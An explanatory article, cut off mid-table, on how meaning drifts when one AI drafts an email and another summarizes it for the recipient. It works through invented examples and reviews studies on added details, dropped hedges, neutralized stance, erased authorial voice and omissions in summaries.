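# How meaning changes when AI drafts a message and AI summarizes it for the reader

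## Messages with an AI at each end

In two-ended AI mediation, one AI system drafts or edits a message and another condenses or explains it for the recipient. Email software now commonly offers both features. Using them together raises the question of how much of the sender's meaning reaches the recipient, and what the AI systems add to it.

Suppose a manager types two lines to an assistant: "tell Priya client review probably moving to Thursday, not confirmed yet. need her slides before it, cost ones matter most". The assistant turns this into four paragraphs, with a hope that Priya's week is going well, an explanation that the review will probably move to Thursday once the client confirms, a request for the slides by the end of Wednesday so that everyone has time to read them, a particular mention of the cost slides, and thanks. The manager skims the draft and sends it. In Priya's inbox,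 a summary appears under the subject line: "Client review moved to Thursday. Slides due by end of Wednesday."

The exchange is fictional and the damage is mild, but Priya now thinks the move is settled, is working to a deadline her manager never set, and doesn't know that the cost slides come first. The sender's AI added the deadline at the drafting step, where it writes a message from a short instruction or edits the sender's own text. The recipient's AI dropped "probably" and the costs at the summarizing step, where it shortens the message. It kept the made-up deadline, since nothing in the four paragraphs marked it as a guess.

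### The path in five stages

| Stage | In the example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the sender means | A likely change of day; slides wanted, costs above all | The manager |
| 2. The instruction typed | Two lines | The manager and the drafting AI |
| 3. The message sent | Four paragraphs | Both people and both AIs |
| 4. The summary | Two short sentences | Priya and the summarizing AI |
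| 5. What the recipient understands | A fixed day and a Wednesday deadline | Priya |

Meaning drift is any difference, caused by the AI steps, between what the sender meant and what the recipient takes the message to say. The definition excludes differences with other causes, because people wrote vague emails and misread them long before AI was involved. If Priya had received the manager's own two lines and overlooked "probably", that would have been an ordinary misreading.

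The full message is the only text that both people can open, and each has a reason to skip it. In *With AI, Email May Actually Morph Into a Task List*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2025) argued that even as the fear of outright errors fades, senders still have to read the draft to know what they are telling someone, and that this reading takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. On the other side, Priya has a summary so that she doesn't have to read four paragraphs. The manager never sees that summary and so can't notice that "probably" is missing, which removes one ordinary chance to correct a misunderstanding.

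Older theories of communication already described this kind of loss. In *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues (2025) draw on Warren Weaver, who separated three levels at which a message can fail: whether the symbols arrive, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether they have the intended effect. Email has more or less solved the first problem, since every character of the four paragraphs reaches Priya, so drift happens at the other two levels. The paper also draws on Wilbur Schramm, who held that a sender always leaves something out when encoding an idea into symbols, and that the receiver fills the gap from shared experience. Priya might know, for instance, that this client reschedules every month and that "Thursday" is never a firm date. Errors come when the receiver fills the gap wrongly. When language models draft and summarize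 the message, software does part of the leaving out and part of the filling in, and it may lack the experience that the two colleagues share.

Aoyama and colleagues built a prototype in which each person chats only with an agent that stands in for the other person, and the agents pass information between themselves. In their example, Alice mentions that she went to the cinema yesterday, her agent passes on that she went on 12 September, and Bob's agent later brings up a trip to the movie theater "yesterday", which is right only if that conversation takes place on the 13th. Alice and Bob have no shared text to check. The designers want the content to change, for example by stripping the outbursts from a political argument, and they call such changes "modulation" instead of error. Their paper is a design proposal and does not measure drift, so it is useful here mostly as a contrast with email,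 where nobody chose the changes.

### What the model does at each step

Both assistants in the example are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model takes in the instruction, any earlier emails the product supplies, and the words already produced, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts existing text well, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

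Drafting and summarizing are the same operation with different proportions of input to output. The manager's instruction has 20 words and the finished email perhaps 150, so most of the email must come from elsewhere. Some of it may come from earlier messages in the thread, and the rest comes from what such requests usually include, such as a deadline when someone asks for slides before a meeting. The summarizing model then reduces the 150 words to eleven. It can copy "Thursday" exactly from the email, but it must leave out nine-tenths of the text. Its only input is the email, so it doesn't have the two typed lines in which the costs stood out.

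An online form carries over a fixed set of fields and rejects the entry if one is empty. AI drafting and summarizing include no such check unless the product adds one.

### What counts as a change

A content unit is a piece of a message that can be checked on its own, such as a date, a figure, a request, a reason or a qualification. The manager's two lines contain four units: the review moves to Thursday, the move is unconfirmed, the slides must come before the review, and the cost slides matter most. Priya's summary keeps the day and the request for slides, omits the other two units and adds a Wednesday deadline.

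A hedge is wording that makes a claim less certain, such as "likely", "may" or the manager's "probably". Because a hedge is often a single word, a summary can drop it and still look complete. Stance is the position a text expresses on a claim, such as for, against or neutral. "Thursday is possible" and "Thursday is ideal" refer to the same day but express different stances.

Checking units one by one takes a lot of time and requires a careful reader or another model. Semantic similarity, a score for how close two texts are in topic and meaning, takes less work. A model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar topics get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The formula is *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.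 A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

Take these two sentences:

- The board has not approved the budget, and the launch is on 12 June.
- The board has approved the budget, and the launch is on 19 June.

In a very simple embedding, each number counts how often one word occurs. The top line of the formula is then 18 and the bottom line is √20 × √19, or about 19.5, which gives a score of 0.92. Someone who acted on the altered sentence would spend money that the board has not released and arrive a week late for the launch, even though the score makes the text look nearly intact.

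Real embeddings come from trained models that account for context and word order, so their scores for this pair would differ, and some models separate a sentence from its negation better than others. They still have the same kind of weakness, because both sentences are about a board, a budget and a launch in June, and one "not" has little effect on a single score for the whole text. A high score is therefore good evidence that a rewrite kept the topic, but not that it kept the commitments.

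### The research field and its name

Researchers call these exchanges AI-mediated communication. The standard definition comes from a 2020 paper by Hancock, Naaman and Levy. *AI-Mediated Communication* defines the term as exchanges between people in which software acts for one of them and changes, extends or writes messages to further that person's goals. The paper contrasts this with the older field of computer-mediated communication, which assumed that a person wrote the message and the technology carried it. The definition excludes conversations with a chatbot that represents nobody, as well as spam filters and news feeds, which select messages without rewriting them.

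The typical tool at the time was Gmail's Smart Reply. It offered three short answers to an incoming email, such as "Sounds good!" or "Tuesday works for me!" (Stanford HAI, *When AI Writes Your Email*, 2020). Most tools helped senders. Hancock and colleagues expected receivers to use AI more and more, but their examples were tools for picking up social cues or detecting emotion and lies.

Two of the dimensions they proposed for sorting such tools fit the five-stage path well. Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to a whole new text. Autonomy is how much it does without the sender's supervision. A drafting assistant can have high magnitude and low autonomy, because the manager sees the four paragraphs and can change them. An automatic summary also rewrites nearly everything, but the sender has no say in it.

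### Drafting and summaries in late 2026

Gmail now turns on both AI drafting and AI summaries for most of its adult users. Google announced the thread summaries in January 2026 along with wider writing tools (Fortune, 2026). In June it released the summaries worldwide to free accounts in eight languages, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026). On November 10 it began giving the summaries and a drafting tool, "Help me write", to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for companies and schools (Google, 2026). Both are on by default, though users and administrators can turn them off. The drafting tool in this rollout is the "non-personalized" version, which works from a simple prompt.

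Over the summer, Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into the window where people write email in Outlook, its email program, and turned it on by default for anyone with a Copilot license (Microsoft, 2026). On the reading side, however, Copilot summarizes a thread only when the reader clicks, according to Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook*. The summary may include numbered links to the emails it draws on. Windows Latest's *Microsoft found another way to force Copilot on you in Outlook* (2026) describes a "Wrap up your day" bubble that appears unprompted in the inbox. Clicking it requests a digest of the last eight hours of mail, with the top three priorities for tomorrow and, at Microsoft's instruction, a motivational phrase at the end.

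Apple goes furthest in showing summaries that nobody requested. According to Apple, when Apple Intelligence is on, Mail on the Mac shows a summary under each unread email unless the user switches this off. Merlin (2024), in *Apple Intelligence and email*, a guide for marketers updated in August 2026, reports from hands-on tests that the summary replaces the preview text. Each recipient's device generates its own summary, so two recipients of one email may see different ones. Merlin could not steer the summaries with special markup or hidden instructions to the AI. The summaries also left out text inside images, so the summary of an invitation with its date and time in a banner image could omit both. The tests date from late 2024, and Apple may have changed the details since.

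The iPhone software that Apple released in September 2026 has a "Write with Siri" button above the keyboard in Mail. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27*, it can draft a whole email in the user's usual style.

Gmail places its automatic summaries on long threads, but the exchange between Priya and her manager involves a single new email of four paragraphs. Outlook would summarize it only if Priya asked. Of the three, Apple Mail would be most likely to show her a summary under the subject line before she opened the email, as in the scene.

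Chat messages can also have an AI at each end. When a user turns on Apple Intelligence, notification summaries are turned on for every installed app that is allowed to send notifications, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. The recipient's phone can therefore summarize a message even if the chat app has no summary feature.

The newest tools work on the whole inbox. Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Google's AI Inbox, which picks out priorities and topics to catch up on, reached Workspace users in October, in English and only in the United States. Microsoft is previewing a similar briefing called Today, which draws on email, calendar and chats, according to Touil (2026) in *Microsoft Today*. Such briefings combine ranking, which Hancock and colleagues excluded from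 their definition, with rewriting, which they included.

### How many people use them

The figure of more than a billion in eWeek's headline is an estimate of how many people have Gmail in a supported language. It doesn't show how many of them read the summaries.

In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp reported for the polling firm Gallup that 52 percent of American workers used AI in their job in the second quarter of 2026, and 15 percent used it daily. Writing was among the most common purposes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives separate figures for uses that correspond to sending and receiving a message: 32 percent had used AI at work to write communications, documentation or instructions, and 31 percent to interpret, translate or summarize information. Both categories include much more than messages.

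Figures for email alone come from weaker surveys by companies. In one by the email firm ZeroBounce, reported by MarketingProfs, 24 percent of 750 employees said they drafted or edited work emails with AI daily or all the time. In Omni Calculator's *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?*, 52 percent of senior leaders said they used AI for work communication several times a day, compared with 22 percent of non-managerial staff. If that gap is real, the manager who typed two lines is a fairly typical sender.

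It is harder to tell how closely senders check AI drafts. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, found that workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That figure covers all kinds of tasks, not just messages, and a person can read a draft closely and find nothing to change.

None of these surveys covers AI use at both ends of the same message, and there appears to be no published figure for how often that happens. Multiplying the two Census shares gives about 10 percent, which is at best the chance that a random sender and a random recipient have each used AI for that sort of task, assuming the two habits are unrelated. It is not a share of messages. Counting messages would also be difficult. When a sender drafts in Outlook and the recipient's iPhone summarizes the result, the two steps happen in different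 companies' software, and neither company may have a record of both. Very few experiments measure how meaning changes over the whole path from sender to reader.

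## What changes when AI drafts or edits the message

AI writing tools can expand or edit a message. In expansion, the sender types a short instruction and the model turns it into a much longer message, mainly by adding content the sender didn't supply. In editing, the sender asks the model to improve a message they have already written, and the model mainly replaces their wording. Nearly all the research looks at AI drafting or editing alone, with no AI summary on the recipient's side.

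### How expansion fills the gaps

In an invented example, someone types "tell Sam I can't do Friday's training, sorry". The assistant writes:

> Hi Sam, I hope you're doing well. Unfortunately, due to a scheduling conflict, I won't be able to attend Friday's training session. I apologize for the short notice. I'll watch the recording over the weekend and would be happy to catch up with you next week.

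The instruction contains only the absence and the apology. The model added a greeting, a reason and an offer to make up for the absence, as such emails usually include these. It had no access to the real reason, and "a scheduling conflict" is a common one. The sender might be ill, or might think the training is pointless. There may be no recording. The model also chose one reading of an ambiguous instruction when it wrote "attend", since the person who can't "do" the training could be the one giving it.

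A stock greeting does the sender no harm, but a false reason may be discovered later, and the promise to watch a recording creates an obligation. These additions can also displace other content in any summary the recipient's AI makes.

A drafting tool could present questions to the sender before it writes, instead of guessing and leaving the sender to spot the guesses. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes ResQ, a browser extension for Gmail that uses a model to generate questions and answer options for the person replying, then drafts the reply from their answers.

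### Additions in real drafts

Real drafts contain the same kinds of additions. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked employed adults in the United States and Japan to write awkward emails to a boss. For two of the three emails, participants could click a button to get a draft that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study measured style and did not count invented details, but the paper includes the scenarios and drafts, so anyone can compare them.

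In one scenario, a boss asks an employee to lead a client proposal, which would take 15 extra hours of work. The employee has to decline because two other projects are due. GPT-5.5's draft declines but then offers to outline the proposal, mentor a colleague who would lead it, or start a first draft, so the employee has now offered to do some of the work they had no time for.

In another scenario, an employee requests leave from Thursday evening through Sunday for a friend's wedding, which the scenario wrongly counts as three working days. One Gemini draft resolved the inconsistency by requesting Wednesday, November 8th, through Friday, November 10th, dates that aren't in the scenario. In the same draft, the employee claims to be already finishing urgent tasks and arranging handovers. A second Gemini draft kept the Thursday evening start and included a promise to ask "my colleague [Name]"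 to handle urgent matters. The sender can see that a name is missing, but nothing in the draft indicates that Gemini added the plan to ask a colleague.

At least one such addition reached a final email. In the third scenario, the employee only has to express concern about a change in data collection method. GPT-5.5's draft also recommended either keeping the old method or running a small pilot of the new one alongside it, and one Japanese participant's submitted email proposed the same two options. The participant may well have agreed with them. The researchers chose the six drafts for their contrasting styles, so the drafts show that models add offers, dates and plans, but not how often they do so.

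On average, 87 to 95 percent of the words in participants' final emails came from the draft, depending on the group and the type of draft. These averages cover only the 175 people who requested a draft both times. Among the Americans, 36 percent did not, and some of them said they wanted to write what they really felt. The emails also weren't going to a real boss, which may have made participants less careful.

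The emails shifted toward the style of the drafts. Sakai and colleagues counted markers of politeness and indirectness, such as apologies and softened requests, per 100 words. Compared with their unaided emails, Americans used 4.9 more of these markers when they worked from a deferential draft, and Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer when they worked from a direct one. Drafts closer to a group's own habits changed the count by about half a marker or less. Sakai and colleagues take this as evidence that culturally mismatched drafts are more disruptive, but much of the difference follows from how much of the drafts people kept. If people keep about nine-tenths of a draft, their emails will roughly match its style, so the change will be largest for people whose usual style differs most from the draft's.

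### Drafts written without an instruction

Some hospital systems use AI to draft replies to patients before the clinician has typed anything. The model has to predict the clinician's entire reply from the patient's message and a summary of the medical record.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared such drafts with replies that clinicians wrote themselves. They split each clinician's reply into sentences and used a trained model to look for matching content in the AI draft. On two sets of messages, drafts from three small models with no special guidance contained 26 and 31 percent of the clinicians' content. Only 7 and 12 percent of the drafts' content matched anything the clinicians had written. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations roughly doubled the share of the drafts' content that matched, but it reduced the share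 of the clinicians' content that appeared in the drafts to 16 or 17 percent.

The drafts matched the clinicians' replies much better in topic than in content. On the first set of messages, they covered 74 percent of the clinicians' broad themes, such as medical planning or empathy. They were especially bad at asking the patient for more information. If a draft gives advice without asking a question the clinician would have asked, such as "Has your pain only been in your lower back?", the advice depends on an assumed answer.

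These figures overstate how much of a draft is wrong, because two competent clinicians would answer the same patient differently, and a clinician may keep a sensible sentence they wouldn't have written. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than writing replies themselves, but the paper estimates editing work from the overlap between texts. Records from daily use are a better guide to time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies, in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. In the examples, they kept the AI's pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

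Clinicians also reject most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of them, far below the near-total retention in the email experiment. Participants in that experiment had asked for a draft, whereas the hospital's system produced one for every message, including the many that nobody answered. Clinicians can still miss errors in the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

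### Essays that stopped taking sides

Expansion can also change the position a text takes. The main evidence comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 paid American participants wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?". The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked.

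People used AI in very different ways. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users because they said AI had generated less than 40 percent of their text, and their chat records matched this. Some refused to have the model write anything, while others used it for research or criticism. One participant asked how money leads to happiness, got a balanced answer describing the relationship as "complex and multifaceted", and still wrote an essay in favor of money. Light users' essays, and their opinions of their own work, resembled those of people who wrote without AI.

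That leaves 27 heavy users. GPT-4o labeled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral, the heavy users' share would be about 51 percent. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. They were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without AI, and reported struggling about as much to write them.

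The finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but participants chose how much to rely on it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, the study's project page, states that the results depend on these choices. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one unaided. The researchers sorted participants before analyzing the essays, which prevented them from sorting to fit the result but doesn't solve this problem. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would solve it, but the first group would include people who barely used AI.

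The paper concludes that the AI-generated essays fail to convey what users think. However, the questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, not about money and happiness, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with the essay. Another weakness is that one model labeled all the essays, and the labels can depend on judgment, such as whether an essay arguing that money helps up to a point counts as neutral. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, and old by late 2026.

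Even so, the tool could plausibly cause a drift toward neutrality. If the instruction gives a topic but no position, the model has to supply one, and the balanced answer in the chat record shows what this model tended to supply. The model has less to guess when the sender states a position, but the experiment did not test how well it would then have kept to that position.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied professional writing, using peer reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. They compared reviews of about 9,000 submissions, each with one review that detection software classed as human and one it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews named clarity as a strength about a third less often, and reproducibility more than twice as often. They gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, although the study's abstract reports a gap of a full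 point rather than 0.3. Some of the difference may lie in the reviewers, since they chose whether to use AI and nobody knows what notes they gave it, but both groups judged the same submissions.

### How editing replaces chosen words

When a model edits a message, it usually writes the whole text again, token by token, with the original as part of its input. If it is asked to fix the grammar, the most likely next word is nearly always the one in the original. An instruction such as "make this more professional" makes other words more likely throughout, including where the sender chose the wording carefully.

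Suppose, in another invented example, that a reviewer writes: "I can't sign off on this yet. The numbers on page 4 look wrong to me. Can you check them by Tuesday?" The assistant makes it more professional:

> Thank you for putting this together. Before we finalize the document, it would be worth reviewing the figures on page 4 to ensure accuracy, ideally by Tuesday.

The new version keeps the page number and the day, but it turns the refusal to sign off into a remark about timing and the suspected error into a routine check. It also drops the "you" from "Can you check them", so it's no longer clear who should do the work, and "ideally" loosens the deadline. None of these changes adds a false fact, and the reviewer may approve the new version because it sounds better, without noticing that the recipient could now reasonably send the document out.

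### Eighty-six essays, revised by people and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues studied how AI editing changes text that people have already written, using essays collected in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each of 86 university students had written an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the piece themselves. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, to compare each AI revision with the student's own.

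The researchers turned every version into an embedding and plotted it in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the plot where no human essay lay. All three models did this, with GPT-5 mini producing the largest shifts and Claude Haiku the smallest. In the paper's examples, the shared direction included more support for self-driving cars. This kind of opinion bias matters most when many people's posts pass through the same tools.

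The wording also changed in consistent ways. Students who revised their own essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. When the models made general revisions, pronouns fell by 40 to 60 percent and adjectives rose by 57 to 90 percent. The models also replaced personal anecdotes with impersonal argument. One student had joked that self-driving cars sounded like something from *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the passage, Gemini removed the reference to the film and added that the cars have a "complex dual potential". Losing pronouns could do more harm in an email than in an essay, because "I" and "you" often show who has decided something and who has to act.

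Some of the shift in the embeddings must come from style, because replacing plain words with formal ones also changes a text's embedding, and the models replaced many words. The shift alone therefore doesn't show that the argument changed.

In the paper's "minimal" edits condition, the prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Pronouns fell by 31 to 56 percent, and the paper reports that models changed meaning even when told to make minimal edits. These results show what happens when someone asks for a rewrite, so they may not apply to light edits.

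When prompted to revise for grammar, the models shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on the researchers' scale without the expert's comments, and by 0.033 to 0.042 with them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as surface errors, so the models had received two conflicting requests and partly followed the comments. Measured with another embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, compared with 0.225 to 0.347 for the same-length rewrites. A sender who asks only for grammar corrections can therefore expect much less drift than one who asks for a rewrite.

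An edit can contain a serious error even when the average change is small. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit dropped the hedge "perhaps", reversed the comparison and added a condition. The first half of the new sentence is now a reason to doubt the second. The expert's comments may have prompted the added condition, but they seem unlikely to have prompted the reversal.

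### Losing the author's voice

Heavy users in the essay experiment felt that their texts no longer sounded like them. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured something close to this with software that guesses who wrote a text. They trained the software on each author's older writing, then tested it on new messages before and after a model had rewritten them. Their measure, the Idiolect Erasure Rate, is the drop in accuracy:

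erasure rate = accuracy on the original messages − accuracy on the rewritten messages

An idiolect is one person's habitual way of using language. The researchers used three collections that predate generative AI, including emails from the energy company Enron. Their main rewriting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small one. With a prompt to rewrite for clarity and professionalism, the more style-sensitive of their two author-guessing programs, LUAR, gave these results:

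| Texts | Accuracy by chance | On the originals | After heavy rewriting | Erasure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
| Enron email, 20 authors | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| Reuters news, 25 authors | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

The program named the right author for 57 of the 80 original Enron emails but only 15 of the rewritten versions. Its accuracy on the news articles barely changed because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which still identified the author. Signatures explain part of the email result. When the researchers removed sign-off names and quoted text, accuracy on the original emails fell to 58 percent, and rewriting still lowered it by 39 percentage points.

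GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash also produced drops of 52 to 61 points on the blogs and emails, so the effect isn't limited to tiny models. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice helped with surface features such as characteristic words and letter sequences, but LUAR still lost most of the signal. Using more messages didn't solve the problem. With eight original blog posts by one person, the program identified the author every time, but with rewritten posts its success rate leveled off at around 50 percent. Lighter correction did much less damage. An older kind of grammar corrector, which doesn't generate new text, caused a drop of only 15 points on the blogs.

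Malik and Awan found that the rewritten messages stayed close to the originals in topic and meaning, so the loss of voice is not in itself meaning drift. It can lead to drift when the recipient relies on style to interpret the message. For example, a colleague may know that a manager writes "fine" when annoyed and "great" when pleased, but can't tell the two moods apart if the assistant turns both words into "Thank you for the update." The study tested software rather than human readers, and people who know the sender may recognize signs that LUAR doesn't use. It also didn't compare AI with human editors, who might erase some of an author's habits too.

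### When the help improves the message

Many people write unclear or needlessly harsh emails, which AI can improve. *Research finds that AI-generated business emails are effective* (University of Florida, 2024) describes a study in which almost 900 professionals judged AI-generated business messages to be effective, confident and direct. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, in which evaluators often rated the drafts at least as clear and informative as clinicians' own replies. These ratings cover only how a message reads, and a clear message can still contain a promise that the sender never made.

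In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether emails achieve a goal, using a game in which the player is a human resources officer who has to resolve a delicate situation by email. GPT-4o plays the recipient and then judges whether the email worked. This puts AI at both ends, although the AI doesn't summarize the message. People's emails passed 23.5 percent of the time, while those of the two best models passed 48 and 54 percent of the time. The best results often came from having a model rewrite a person's email. In one scenario, the player has to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening the employee's enthusiasm. Emails that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote by themselves passed about 40 percent of the time, but nearly all the human emails they rewrote passed.

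According to the paper, many of the human emails had the right message in the wrong tone. That suggests a useful division of labor in which the person decides what to say and the model makes it easier to accept. The paper also suggests that the results may reflect the preferences of the judge, GPT-4o. The researchers scored the refusals for tact and marked down emails that tried to soften the refusal with perks such as noise-canceling headphones, because extra offers can cause trouble later. Human emails had the lowest average score, and emails that Claude and Gemini models wrote alone had the highest. When those models rewrote human emails, the scores fell in between, in or near the range that GPT-4o preferred. The pass rates therefore depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o may favor the way models write, and some of the other models that the researchers tried as judges disagreed with it.

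The same study found that AI rewriting pushed human emails toward high formality and high empathy, whatever their original tone. When the researchers asked a Qwen model to rewrite emails with as little of either as possible, it failed until they gave it examples of blunt emails written by people. A customer whose complaint a company has ignored for a month may want to sound angry, and a polite version would understate how serious the matter has become.

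Real recipients have so far reacted less than the game would suggest. In *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies spent three weeks sending work emails that were either written unaided or rewritten by GPT-5 in a playful or professional tone. Across 16,880 emails, playful rewriting made the language more positive, and professional rewriting made it less positive. Neither directly changed how often recipients opened or answered the emails, or how quickly they replied.

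Emails that were more positive than a sender's usual ones got more replies, and the paper concludes that AI affects recipients through emotional tone. But the researchers did not assign positivity itself at random. People write cheerfully when they have good news or an easy request, and those emails might get more replies however they are worded. The more positive emails were also more likely to be opened, before the recipient could have read more than a subject line and a preview, which fits that explanation better than the paper's. Opens and replies also do not show whether recipients understood what the senders meant.

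## What changes when AI condenses the message

Nearly all the evidence on the summarizing step covers that step alone. Much of it comes from texts longer than an email, such as company reports, scientific papers and medical consultations.

### Four operations, four errors

Researchers studied how people condense texts long before language models could do it. In 2000, according to *A comprehensive review of automatic text summarization techniques* (2023), Jing and McKeown analyzed abstracts that people had written. The operations they identified included combining sentences, changing their grammar, paraphrasing and generalizing. If we add the choice of what to keep, a summary involves selecting, merging, generalizing and rephrasing. Any of these can go wrong, as with this invented email:

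> Hi Tom, we can pay the supplier's second invoice if the auditors approve the first. Please send me the signed contract by 5 May and the revised budget by 12 May. Some regional offices have had trouble with the new expense form. Could you check whether yours has?

| Operation | Faulty summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting: keeping some content units and leaving out others | "We can pay the supplier's second invoice." | The auditors' condition is gone |
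| Merging: combining units in one statement | "Contract and budget due 5 May." | The budget now has the contract's deadline |
| Generalizing: replacing a detail with something broader | "Regional offices are having trouble with the new expense form." | "Some" offices became offices in general |
| Rephrasing: using other words or grammar | "Tom's office is checking the expense form." | A request became a report that work is under way |

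The merged deadline does Tom little harm, since the budget only arrives a week early. The lost condition could lead him to pay an invoice too soon, and the lost request means that nobody checks the form.

The four names describe differences that a person can find by comparing the two texts, not separate stages that a language model performs. Very short summaries, such as the one or two sentences that may appear under a subject line, probably involve a lot of merging. In three collections of human-written summaries, *Scoring Sentence Singletons and Pairs for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) found that the first sentence was more likely than later ones to combine several source sentences, perhaps because it has to give an overview.

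### Misleading without a false sentence

A contradiction is a statement in the summary that conflicts with the message, such as "Contract and budget due 5 May". An omission is a content unit missing from the summary. "Contract due 5 May, budget due 12 May" is correct, but if Tom reads nothing else, he won't know he has to check the expense form. Every summary omits something, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing unit.

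The dropped condition falls somewhere in between. Every word of "We can pay the supplier's second invoice" comes from the email, but without the "if" the sentence promises more than the sender did. Copying whole sentences doesn't solve the problem either. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) lists ways summaries made only of copied sentences still mislead, for example when a pronoun is copied without the thing it refers to or when the chosen sentences lead readers to expect a different outcome. If a summary contained only the second and fourth sentences of Tom's email, he would have to guess what "yours" was supposed to have had.

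Omissions are also harder to check for, because the summary contains no wrong words to point to. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for them by altering the source. The method would test whether a summary covers the budget deadline by replacing "12 May" in the email with other dates and having a model compute how probable the same summary is each time. The probability should change noticeably if the summary includes the date and much less if it doesn't.

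The best counts of omissions come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) describes missing information as the most common failure that evaluations now find in AI summaries of patient records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up between 54 and 86.3 percent of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations.

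Fox and colleagues then tested whether AI could find such errors. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and had a second model score each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of the checker, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing one, where 50% is chance. Approval from an AI checker is therefore weak evidence that a summary is complete.

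### Twenty bullets and a different decision

Omissions matter most when they change what the reader does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each document into exactly 20 bullet points. It was told to choose the 20 most material facts and put one fact or figure in each bullet. The bullets came to between 4 and 5 percent of the document's length, and Priya's summary was not much longer relative to its original.

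Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. They read either the full document or the bullets and estimated how likely the stock was to lose more than 5 percent in the next quarter, gain more than 5 percent, or land in between. The researchers averaged three runs and treated the most likely outcome as the decision. They counted a flip when the bullets led to a different decision from the full document.

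They also measured smaller shifts in probability with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if the full document gives 20 percent for a loss, 50 percent for neutral and 30 percent for a gain, while the bullets give 10, 40 and 50 percent, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the decision changes from neutral to a gain.

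Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full documents. The rates of flipped decisions were:

| What the model read | Quarterly filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
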